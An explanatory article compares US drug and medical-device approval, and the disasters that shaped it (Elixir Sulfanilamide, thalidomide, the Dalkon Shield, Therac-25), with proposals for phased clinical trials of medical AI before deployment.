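# Drug and medical device approval as a model for testing clinical AI before deployment

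## What must a drug or device show before it is sold?

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, that the medicine is safe and has the effect the company claims. This examination of evidence is called premarket review, and most countries with a large medicines market have some version of it. Medical devices, which range from elastic bandages to pacemakers, also face premarket review, though how much depends on the harm a device could do. Device law now also covers much clinical AI, meaning software that uses machine learning to inform, direct or make decisions in patient care. Machine-learning programs learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The device rules that have so far applied to clinical AI differ from the rules for drugs,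 though people who want stricter testing of such software often cite drug approval as the model.

### Why the seller has to prove it

Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market without an approved application, which must contain full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety. Doubt counts against the seller, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) allows a drug to be refused when tests show it is unsafe, when tests fail to show it is safe, or when there is too little information.

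In a dispute over a group of enzyme drugs, for example, the makers had studies and experts who testified that the studies proved the drugs effective. In April 1981, an administrative law judge went through the studies one at a time and found that none met the requirements for a well-controlled investigation. The judge held that the makers had not met their "statutory burden" of producing evidence, and did not have to find that the drugs were useless. This account comes from the later court opinion in *Warner-Lambert v. Heckler*, hosted by Justia.

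Buyers can judge most goods for themselves. They soon notice a bad kettle, but they may not notice a bad medicine, because patients get better or worse for reasons unrelated to treatment. Suppose seven in ten people with some illness recover within two weeks whether or not they are treated. A doctor who gives ten of them a worthless pill will see about seven recover, and could reasonably credit the pill. An individual doctor is also unlikely to notice if a drug does harm by lowering the recovery rate from seven in ten to six in ten.

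The FDA's rule on drug studies, *Adequate and well-controlled studies* in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists what an observer can mistake for a drug's effect: spontaneous change in the disease, the placebo effect (improvement that comes from expecting to be treated) and biased observation. Under the same rule, the agency will not consider isolated case reports.

The remedy is a control group, comparable patients who do not get the new drug. They may get a placebo (an inactive look-alike), a different dose, no treatment or an established treatment. Researchers may also compare their patients with records of earlier ones, but the Code of Federal Regulations usually reserves these historical controls for special circumstances, such as cancers with high and predictable mortality, or general anaesthetics, whose effect is obvious. When the control group gets an established treatment and both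 groups do equally well, the result could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did.

A doctor who chooses which patients get a new drug may unintentionally pick the healthier ones. A randomised trial instead assigns patients, or whole sites such as hospitals, to the intervention or the comparison by chance. This tends to balance the groups for age, severity of disease and characteristics that nobody thought to measure. The groups can still end up unbalanced, but statisticians can calculate how often chance alone would produce a given result. Most randomised trials also use blinding, which keeps patients, researchers or both from knowing who received what.

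### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Developers first test a drug in cell cultures and animals. The MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* puts this stage at 2 to 6.5 years. Before giving the drug to people, the developer must send the FDA an investigational new drug application. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the application contains animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the proposed studies and data from any earlier use in humans. FDA staff have 30 days to review it. They can let the study begin or impose a clinical hold, for instance because volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the investigators lack qualifications. Holds are rare, and the agency more often sends comments meant to improve the trial.

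Testing in people then proceeds in phases. The sizes and lengths below are the ones the FDA gives in that guide.

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | What researchers want to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How the body handles the drug, what dose it tolerates, acute side effects |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of effectiveness, common side effects |
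| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits the patients it is meant for, and at what risk |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Safety and use in ordinary practice |

These are conventions more than strict limits. The legal definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation* allow the phases to overlap and put the usual phase 3 study at several hundred to several thousand people, while the MSD Manuals give figures as high as 30,000. Trial designs become stricter in later phases. In phase 1, everyone involved often knows what the volunteers are taking (Joy, *Different Phases of Clinical Trials and What They Mean*), whereas a phase 3 trial typically compares two groups and hides the assignment from both patients and doctors. The main study on which a regulator bases its decision is called the "pivotal trial" and is usually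 a phase 3 trial.

The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2, and 25 to 30% from phase 3. Together, those rates mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. All hundred had looked promising enough in animals for a company to pay for human trials, so promising laboratory results are a weak guide to what a drug will do for patients.

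### "Substantial evidence"

A developer whose trials succeed files a marketing application. To approve it, the FDA must find "substantial evidence" that the drug is effective. Congress defined this as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have the effect its label claims under the conditions of use on the label. The drug must also be safe. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (June 2026) explains that since all drugs have adverse effects, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks in the use described. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

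The choice of which effect to measure matters as much as the strength of the evidence for it. The FDA prefers a clinical endpoint, a measure of how patients feel or function, or whether they survive. Developers may instead use a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory value or the size of a tumour, if they can justify the link between the surrogate and the outcome that patients care about. A surrogate lets a trial be shorter or smaller, but the trial then relies on the assumption that an effect on the surrogate predicts an effect on that outcome.

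The FDA now generally expects fewer trials before it approves a drug than it used to. The *Step 3* guide still states that developers need data from two large, controlled trials, but since 1997 Congress has allowed the FDA to accept one such trial plus "confirmatory evidence". Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the novel drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, by Prasad and Makary (2026), two of the FDA's leaders at the time, made one pivotal trial the official default. The advocacy group Public Citizen criticised the change and pointed out that the two had cited no evidence for the surge in drug development they predicted.

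The June draft would write the new single-trial default into guidance, but it sets a demanding standard for that trial. If a developer has no strong supporting evidence from related trials, the FDA expects the trial to be "highly persuasive", with a broad population at several sites, current standard care as the comparison, an outcome such as death or irreversible illness, and few missing data. In *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter nonetheless suggests that the draft might shift the burden onto the agency to justify requesting a second trial.

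Requiring a second trial screens out most of the worthless drugs that pass the first. By convention, a drug passes a trial if a worthless drug would produce a result at least as good less than 2.5% of the time. Of 1,000 worthless drugs, about 25 would pass one trial, and fewer than one would pass two independent trials. How much this matters depends on how many of the drugs entering trials are worthless. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 candidates work, and a trial detects 90 of them. It will also pass 22 or 23 of the 900 that do not work, so a fifth of the apparent successes are false. If 500 of the 1,000 work, the false share falls below 3%. The FDA therefore warns in the draft that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a single trial of a drug with little prior evidence that it works.

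### Devices: proof in proportion to risk

In 1976, Congress brought devices under a comparable system, graded by risk. According to its page *Classify Your Medical Device*, the FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes. Class I devices have little potential for harm and need only "general controls", such as registration, honest labelling, sound manufacturing and reports of injuries. Class II devices carry moderate risk and may also need "special controls", such as a performance standard. Class III is for devices that sustain life, are implanted or pose a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury, where general and special controls cannot give enough assurance. Small differences can change a product's class. In *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, Piermatteo notes that a manual stethoscope is in class I and needs no premarket review, while an electronic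 one is in class II and does. Piermatteo puts 35% of devices in class I, 53% in class II and 9% in class III, with the rest unclassified.

Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), the strictest route. The maker must supply valid scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, meaning the purpose, patients and users the maker claims. PMA requires clinical evidence, according to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*. Before a clinical study, the maker may need an investigational device exemption, the counterpart of the permission to test a drug in people. An institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects, must also approve the study.

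Even PMA has a looser standard than drug approval. "Valid scientific evidence" can include partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories and reports of significant experience with a marketed device. For a drug, uncontrolled studies cannot be the sole basis for a claim of effectiveness unless the FDA waives the rule.

Most class II devices, and a few in class I, take another route, named after section 510(k) of the federal drug and device statute. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before marketing and argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on the market. Reviewers check that the two have the same intended use, then compare their technology. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that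 the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA "clears" devices that pass but "approves" drugs and PMA devices, and "authorised" covers every route. A cleared device can then serve as a predicate, so a new device may be compared with one that was itself cleared by comparison.

The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains that a new device with no predicate is automatically placed in class III, however harmless it might be. The De Novo route lets the maker of a novel device of low or moderate risk ask the FDA to place it in class I or II instead, on the ground that general or special controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, later products can name the device as their predicate.

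Most moderate-risk devices reach the market by showing equivalence to an existing device, without a trial of whether patients benefit, and this is the most important fact about the system for clinical AI. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes 510(k) review as comparative, whereas PMA requires an independent demonstration. A company with a new blood-pressure monitor must show that it performs as well as an older one, but not that patients who use it live longer. In many cases, no clinical data are necessary. The draft guidance FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023) adds that demanding clinical data when laboratory testing suffices would conflict with the agency's legal duty to use the least burdensome means. Reviewers may want clinical data when the new device has different indications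 for use or different technology, when bench tests cannot settle the matter, or when new risks have been found in the predicate.

Few devices go through PMA. Of about 50,000 devices that makers listed with the FDA between late 2002 and 2007, 1% had entered the market through PMA and 31% through 510(k), according to federal auditors' figures that the National Academies reproduce. The other 67% were exempt from review.

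The FDA defends the arrangement by arguing that stricter review of low-risk products would delay useful devices and draw staff away from the dangerous ones. The average 510(k) submission now runs to more than 1,000 pages, and in any year fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices undergo a recall in either of the two more serious categories. The low recall rate is reassuring about defects that were noticed and reported, but it doesn't measure whether a device that works as designed helps patients, which is what a drug's pivotal trial is meant to test.

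### The European route

The European Union also grades devices by risk, in classes I, IIa, IIb and III, but it does not send them to a central agency. The maker carries out a conformity assessment, assembling a technical file and a clinical evaluation to show that the device meets the requirements of the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues, 2026) notes that this regulation also governs AI devices. For most class I devices, the maker's own declaration is enough. For anything riskier, a notified body has to check the work. Notified bodies are independent organisations, many of them private companies, that national authorities appoint and supervise. The maker chooses one and pays its fees. Its auditors inspect the maker's quality system and examine the technical file, more closely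 for the higher classes, and issue a certificate if they are satisfied. The maker can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the Union. The clinical evaluation need not always include a new trial, since a maker can sometimes rely on published data about an equivalent device. Medicines instead go through the European Medicines Agency or national regulators.

### Clinical AI and the meaning of "accurate"

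Clinical AI products vary a good deal. An image reader marks possible tumours or bleeds on a scan. A risk alert runs in the background of a hospital's record system and warns staff when a patient seems to be deteriorating. A conversational assistant answers questions from patients or clinicians in ordinary language. Shanmugam and colleagues observe that such systems mostly enter care to aid a clinician's judgement rather than replace it. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends mainly on its intended use.

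Makers of image readers and risk alerts usually report how often the system is right, which takes more than one number. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. A clinician who sees an alarm wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true, gives that likelihood.

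Take a risk alert with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, on a ward where 5% of patients have the condition. Of 1,000 patients, 50 are ill, and the system flags 45 of them and misses 5. The other 950 are well, and it wrongly flags 95 of them. Staff therefore receive 140 alarms, of which 45 are true, or about 32%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × share ill) ÷ [(sensitivity × share ill) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share ill)]

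As with working drugs in the trials above, when ill patients are rare, even a small error rate among the many healthy ones produces more false alarms than there are ill patients to find. The predictive value therefore depends on both the system and where it is used. If the maker had tested this alert on records in which half the patients were ill, 90% of its alarms would have been true. On the ward, where a smaller share of patients are ill, the same software's figure is 32%.

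## Which disasters produced these rules?

In 1937, almost none of these requirements existed. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, an American company could sell a new medicine without sending the government any information about it. If a label falsely claimed a cure, prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud buyers. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that a former shirt salesman promoted for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used it, but the jury sided with him.

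### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a good drug for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. Massengill's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments. Nobody tested the mixture for toxicity, and the law did not require such tests. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) notes that a few simple animal tests would have shown that it was lethal, and that medical journals had already reported kidney damage from diethylene glycol.

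Reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association on 11 October, and its laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists then searched for the bottles by checking thousands of sales slips and questioning the company's salesmen. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made. Those six gallons killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) puts the number at 105.

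The FDA could seize the product only because of its name. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol. It did not, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the company would have broken no law.

A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It passed after the deaths, and President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. The Act required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object within 60 days.

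### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

By 1957, the West German company Chemie Grünenthal was selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill. According to the historian Warsh (2018), it seemed so harmless that people could buy it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for severe morning sickness. Tantibanchachai writes in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that by the end of the decade companies were marketing it in 46 countries, with sales almost as high as aspirin's.

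The drug's American distributor, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to the FDA on 12 September 1960. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency six weeks earlier. In recollections the FDA later published, Kelsey explains that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a newcomer.

FDA reviewers could hold an application past its 60-day deadline by declaring it incomplete, provided they told the company what was missing. Kelsey and two other reviewers, a chemist and an animal pharmacologist, found gaps in Merrell's application for thalidomide. It contained about thirty reports from doctors, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. Animals had tolerated large doses, but they absorbed the drug poorly, so their survival might not show that it was safe for people who absorbed more of it. Kelsey sent the first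 "incomplete" letter on 10 November 1960, which restarted the 60 days, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* Merrell sent more material, which the reviewers also found incomplete.

Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative had seen the letter but had not mentioned it to her. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, it might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug's use only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do another study, though it offered to put a warning on the label. The company kept pressing for a decision before Christmas, when it expected its best sales of sedatives.

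Meanwhile, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz was investigating a series of babies born with severe malformations. In his first questionnaires, about 20% of the mothers reported taking thalidomide during pregnancy. When he asked again, naming the drug, half of them did. Lenz reported his suspicion to Grünenthal on 15 November 1961, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, independently reached the same conclusion. On 30 November, Merrell told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug. Tantibanchachai puts the worldwide total at more than 10,000 babies with birth defects.

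The news surprised Kelsey, who had not predicted missing limbs. She describes her objections as theoretical, based largely on the lack of evidence that the drug was safe. Reviewers can rarely predict what a particular drug will do, so the episode is a better argument for putting the burden of proof on the seller than a correct prediction would have been.

The FDA was still reviewing the thalidomide application when the harm became known, as Hooper and Henderson (2024) point out in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*. The popular account, in which the agency had already rejected the drug, is wrong. The FDA could easily have approved it. The 1938 law did not specify which tests a company had to do, and a more careful application might have got through. The American cardiologist Helen Taussig, who travelled to Germany to examine the affected children, was convinced that the US system would have approved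 the drug.

### "Investigational" tablets

While its application to sell thalidomide was pending, Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 were pregnant. This was officially a clinical trial, but Kelsey recalls that the company's salesmen were familiarising doctors with a product they described as almost approved, and that doctors were told they need not bother much with records. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental.

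The FDA knew of only thirty or forty investigators. Merrell sent its first warning letters, in December 1961, to a limited group of doctors. The agency did not receive the complete list of investigators until late April 1962. Its staff then set out to visit every doctor on the list to collect leftover tablets and ask about pregnancies.

Seventeen births were linked to thalidomide. Kelsey attributes ten of them to the trial supplies and at least seven to tablets obtained overseas. Hooper and Henderson give a total of 12. Either figure could be too low, since records were poor and nobody knows how many pregnancies ended in miscarriage or stillbirth.

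The unrecorded distribution also misled an investigator in Germany. H. Weicker, who suspected thalidomide, wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen more of these deformities. Only Cincinnati, where Merrell was based, reported cases. Weicker believed the drug was on general sale in the United States, so he expected cases all over the country. When he did not find them, he concluded thalidomide could not be the cause.

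### The 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices and extravagant advertising. His bill was losing momentum until newspapers broke the thalidomide story in the summer of 1962. Congress then unanimously passed a revised version without his original price controls, and President Kennedy signed it as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October.

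| | 1906 Act | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments and the rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed before sale | None | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| If the FDA did not respond | No application needed | Sale could begin after 60 days | Sale could not begin |
| Trials in people | No federal control | Little federal control | Company must first send the FDA its plans and animal data; patients must consent, with some exceptions |

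The amendments also gave the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, required companies to report adverse events, and set standards for manufacturing. Senator Jacob Javits of New York added the consent requirement at the last minute, after asking whether people knew they were receiving experimental drugs. Kelsey considered the control of trials the greatest change, and it also most directly addressed what Merrell had done.

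The demand for proof of effectiveness came out of Kefauver's hearings, where pharmacologists explained how far the typical drug study fell short of a controlled one. Thalidomide explains it less well, because the drug did help people sleep, and a well-run trial could have shown this without including any pregnant women. But Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, told Meadows that thalidomide put the 1938 law "in play" and gave Congress the opportunity to make major changes.

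According to an FDA history, no drug is "truly safe unless it is also effective", since a patient who takes a useless drug risks side effects without any benefit and may go without a treatment that works. Even before 1962, the agency sometimes required proof that a drug for a deadly disease worked if an effective treatment already existed.

Other countries changed their laws too. Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, which at first relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Medicines Act of 1968 made licensing compulsory. A 1965 directive of the European Economic Community required member states to authorise medicines before sale. West Germany passed a much stricter drug law in 1976.

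### How many of the older drugs worked?

The 1962 law also required the FDA to review the drugs it had accepted since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. About 4,000 were still on the market. The agency hired the National Academy of Sciences, which convened thirty panels of six experts each. Between 1966 and 1969, the panels examined the companies' evidence for about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses.

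According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the panels rated only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed, and rated 40% of the uses less than effective. The 12% figure is low partly because the average drug had nearly five approved uses, and a single unsupported claim excluded it. The FDA then gathered more data, designed new trials in some cases, and fought companies in hearings and in court. By 1984 it had nearly finished, and had judged that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective.

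Some of that third may have had benefits that the makers, who bore the burden of proof, failed to demonstrate. Still, doctors had prescribed these drugs for years, in many cases presumably believing that they worked. This is strong evidence that user satisfaction cannot replace controlled trials.

### The Dalkon Shield and the 1976 device law

None of this applied to most medical devices. The FDA could act against a dangerous device only once it was on sale, and then had to prove its case. In 1971 the A.H. Robins Company began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that a doctor places in the uterus. The company advertised a very low pregnancy rate, based on a short study by one of the device's inventors, who had a financial interest in it. More than two million American women used the device. Its tail string, made of many fine filaments inside a sheath, could draw bacteria up into the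 uterus. Users suffered pelvic infections, infertility and infected miscarriages, and some died. Robins stopped US sales in 1974.

A government committee recommended grading devices by risk in 1970, before the Dalkon Shield went on sale. Congress adopted that approach in the Medical Device Amendments of May 1976, which created the three classes and premarket approval. Devices already on the market could generally stay there and serve as predicates for new ones. The 510(k) route therefore began as a way to treat new devices like old ones, most of which had never faced premarket review.

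### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, reached the American market through the 510(k) route. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in a 1993 investigation.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. If the strong beam fired with no target in place, it would hit the patient directly. Earlier models had independent hardware that prevented this, but the Therac-25 relied on software. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it within a few seconds. The screen showed the correction, but part of the program had not registered it, and the machine fired the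 strong beam without the target. The clinic's physicist and the operator later reproduced the fault by practising the keystrokes until they could enter them fast enough. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same programming error, but its hardware had stopped the beam.

After earlier accidents, the maker had assured users that the machine could not overdose a patient. A 510(k) application depends on a device's similarity to older ones, and here that similarity was misleading because the older machines had a safeguard that the new one lacked.

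The FDA declared the machine defective in 1986 and required the maker to correct it, but Congress did not pass a law on medical software in response. A 1990 law did require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The federal reporting rule had previously covered only manufacturers and importers.

### Does reform need a disaster?

Carpenter and Sin call it a commonplace among scholars that new regulation follows crises and scandals (*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, 2007). In *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, Wax told The Scientist that "it took a disaster like this" to get senators to vote. The American laws of 1938, 1962 and 1976 fit this pattern, but reformers had begun work before each disaster. The deaths and injuries got their stalled proposals through Congress, sometimes with requirements that had little to do with the injuries.

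Disasters do not always lead to reform. Ballentine quotes Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA in 1937, complaining that the drug dinitrophenol had been killing and blinding people for years. Reform can also happen without a disaster, as in 2003, when Congress gave the FDA clear authority to require studies of drugs in children after a court overturned the agency's own rule on such studies.

The harms that changed drug law were unusually easy to trace. Elixir Sulfanilamide caused kidney failure soon after patients drank from a labelled bottle. Thalidomide caused a rare and conspicuous deformity, but no one established the link until the drug had been on the market for about four years and a doctor asked about it by name.

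A missed diagnosis is much less conspicuous. If radiologists miss 10 of every 100 cancers and a faulty image reader raises that to 13, nothing distinguishes the three additional patients from the other ten. Doctors have always missed some cancers, and a doctor usually signs the report. The problem would be revealed only if someone deliberately compared the rates with and without the software. The review of older drugs is a closer precedent for this kind of failure. Congress ordered that review, and experts found that a large share of established treatments had no proven benefit, a problem no disaster had exposed.

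Several writers on AI nonetheless cite these disasters. *The Challenges of Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a commentary on software that advises clinicians, observes that regulation has often advanced after failures like thalidomide exposed its weaknesses. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approval rules for the most capable general AI models, likens AI regulation, which leaves so much to developers, to drug regulation in the 1930s. The comparison fits clinical AI less well, because Massengill faced no premarket review, whereas many makers of clinical AI must go through at least 510(k) review.

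*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses thalidomide to argue against the deregulation in the US government's AI Action Plan of 2025. It concedes an important difference, that drugs do physical harm while the harms of AI are systemic. The difference is smaller in medicine, since a patient with an unnoticed brain bleed is physically harmed whether a clinician or an AI missed it. The paper goes too far in claiming that the 1962 amendments ensured such a disaster would not happen again, because the painkiller Vioxx passed its trials under those rules and still injured many patients.

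In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon want to catch the dangers of medical AI before they cause a disaster. They argue that laboratory-style testing is not enough to show that these systems are safe, and that no regulator is seriously considering drug-style trials before the systems go on sale.

Hooper and Henderson think that people have learned the wrong lesson from thalidomide even for drugs, and that myths about the episode have led the FDA to obstruct many beneficial drugs. In *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation*, Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues (2026) focus more on the period before the 1976 law, when device makers faced inconsistent rules across states. They warn that new state AI laws could recreate that problem for AI-enabled devices. Their argument supports a single federal standard but leaves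 open how much evidence that standard should require.

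## What is each trial phase for, and what would it be for AI?

Merrell gave thalidomide to about 20,000 Americans without having studied it in early pregnancy. Staged testing exists to prevent this kind of exposure. A company must first test a drug on a few dozen people to answer basic questions, and the drug goes on to hundreds and then thousands only if it does well.

The size of a trial also limits which harms it can detect. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in a hundred, a phase 1 trial of 50 people has a 60% chance of including no cases. A phase 3 trial of 3,000 people would almost certainly include several, and would have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a reaction that affects one patient in a thousand. Even that trial would probably miss a reaction that affects one in 10,000, which is one reason regulators keep collecting reports after approval.

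### How many drugs fail, and where

Norstella, a company that sells data on drug development, reports success rates for 2014 to 2023 in *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* Of the drugs in each phase, 47% got through phase 1, 28% through phase 2 and 55% through phase 3. Of those that companies submitted to a regulator, 92% eventually reached the market. Together these rates mean that 6.7% of the drugs that entered phase 1 ended up on sale. The FDA's estimates imply nearly the same overall success rate but put more of the failures in phase 3, where they cost the most.

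Suppose 100 drugs enter testing, and each phase 1 trial enrols 50 people, each phase 2 trial 300 and each phase 3 trial 2,000. At Norstella's rates, 47 drugs reach phase 2 and 13 reach phase 3, so the trials enrol about 45,000 people in total. If all 100 drugs went straight to phase 3, the trials would enrol 200,000 people, most of them to test drugs that a smaller study could have ruled out.

Success rates used to be higher. Chancellor (2024) traces the widely quoted figure of about 10% to a 2014 article. According to Norstella, the rate fell most sharply in phase 1, from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in the most recent three years. This is partly good news, because companies now measure biomarkers (laboratory signs of a biological effect) earlier and abandon drugs that show none before paying for a larger trial.

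The decline may have levelled off. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide rates did not change from the previous year. Roland also reports that drugs small companies developed with the help of AI had a 75% success rate in phase 1, well above that of comparable drugs, but did no better than the others in phase 2. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the qualities that get a drug through a first safety trial differ from those that make it work.

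### When phase 3 contradicts phase 2

The FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017) describes drugs, vaccines and devices whose promising phase 2 results did not hold up in phase 3. The phase 3 trials failed to confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven. The FDA chose these cases from a larger pool to illustrate the problem, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Torcetrapib, a heart drug made by Pfizer, raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol in phase 2 and again in a phase 3 trial of more than 15,000 patients. But patients who took it in the phase 3 trial were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event than those on placebo, and 58% more likely to die. The Alzheimer's drug semagacestat reduced blood levels of amyloid-beta, a protein that many researchers believe contributes to the disease, but it made patients' thinking and daily functioning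 worse. Both drugs had the intended effect on a surrogate endpoint, but that effect did not predict whether patients would benefit.

Measuring real outcomes in a small trial is not always enough either. Recombinant factor VIIa, a clotting treatment for haemophilia, was also tested on strokes caused by bleeding in the brain. In a placebo-controlled trial of 399 patients, it reduced bleeding, deaths and disability. In the next trial, of nearly 850 patients, it again reduced bleeding, but about 20% of patients died whichever treatment they received. The FDA does not try to explain each reversal, but one likely contributor is that companies take forward their best-looking results, some of which look good by luck.

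Devices can fail in the same way. The CoStar, a drug-coated stent for narrowed heart arteries, was approved in Europe after a small study suggested it did as well as other stents, and doctors there used it widely. The FDA required a large blinded trial before it would approve the stent for American patients. In that trial of 1,700 patients, 11% of those with the CoStar had a heart attack, had an artery narrow again or died of cardiac causes within eight months, compared with 6.9% of those with an established stent.

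Accuracy is also a surrogate endpoint for clinical AI. A correct sepsis alarm helps a patient only if it leads to earlier treatment and the earlier treatment improves the outcome. An accurate alert is therefore at roughly the same stage as torcetrapib when trials had shown its effect on cholesterol but not yet whether it helped patients.

### Two ways to match the phases to AI

In 2023, *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* found that clinical AI still had no widely acknowledged counterpart to the FDA's drug development process, although there were already proposals. Park, Jackson and colleagues, all IBM employees, had set out a sequence from phase 0 to phase 4 in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (2020). Jacqueline You and four colleagues published another proposal in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Anbil and Khot (2026) describe it in detail in *Safe And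 Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*.

| Phase | For a drug | Park and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Laboratory and animal tests | Study what users need, check the data, build and test the algorithm | No separate phase |
| 1 | Dose and acute side effects | Set the threshold for an alarm, test whether users understand the output | Safety: run on old records, or on live data out of sight of clinicians |
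| 2 | Early signs of benefit | Intended users try the system in controlled studies or a pilot | Efficacy: run in the live hospital system, with few staff seeing the output |
| 3 | Benefit against a comparison | Compare care with and without the system | Effectiveness: use in several settings, against the current standard of care |
| 4 | Safety in ordinary practice | Watch for drift and unexpected harm | Monitoring: watch for drift, bias and harm, then update or withdraw |

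Drift is a change in a system's performance as patients, data or practice change.

Park and colleagues' phase 0 takes place before there is any software to test. Researchers watch clinicians at work to find out what would help them, and check whether the data are accurate, complete, representative and up to date. They also measure how well people do the task unaided, because otherwise they can't tell whether the software's score is good. Phase 1 includes simulations in which staff handle invented cases, to find out whether the system overloads them or they trust it more than they should. Phase 2 studies usually measure an intermediate result, such as whether doctors' decisions agree more closely with treatment guidelines. Researchers can use that result to judge whether a large trial is worth running and how big it should be.

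For phase 3, Park and colleagues insist on comparing clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who do not. Many studies instead compare the software with the clinicians, as if it were going to replace them. A system can outperform clinicians in such a study and still add nothing to their work, for instance because it catches the easy cases they would have caught anyway.

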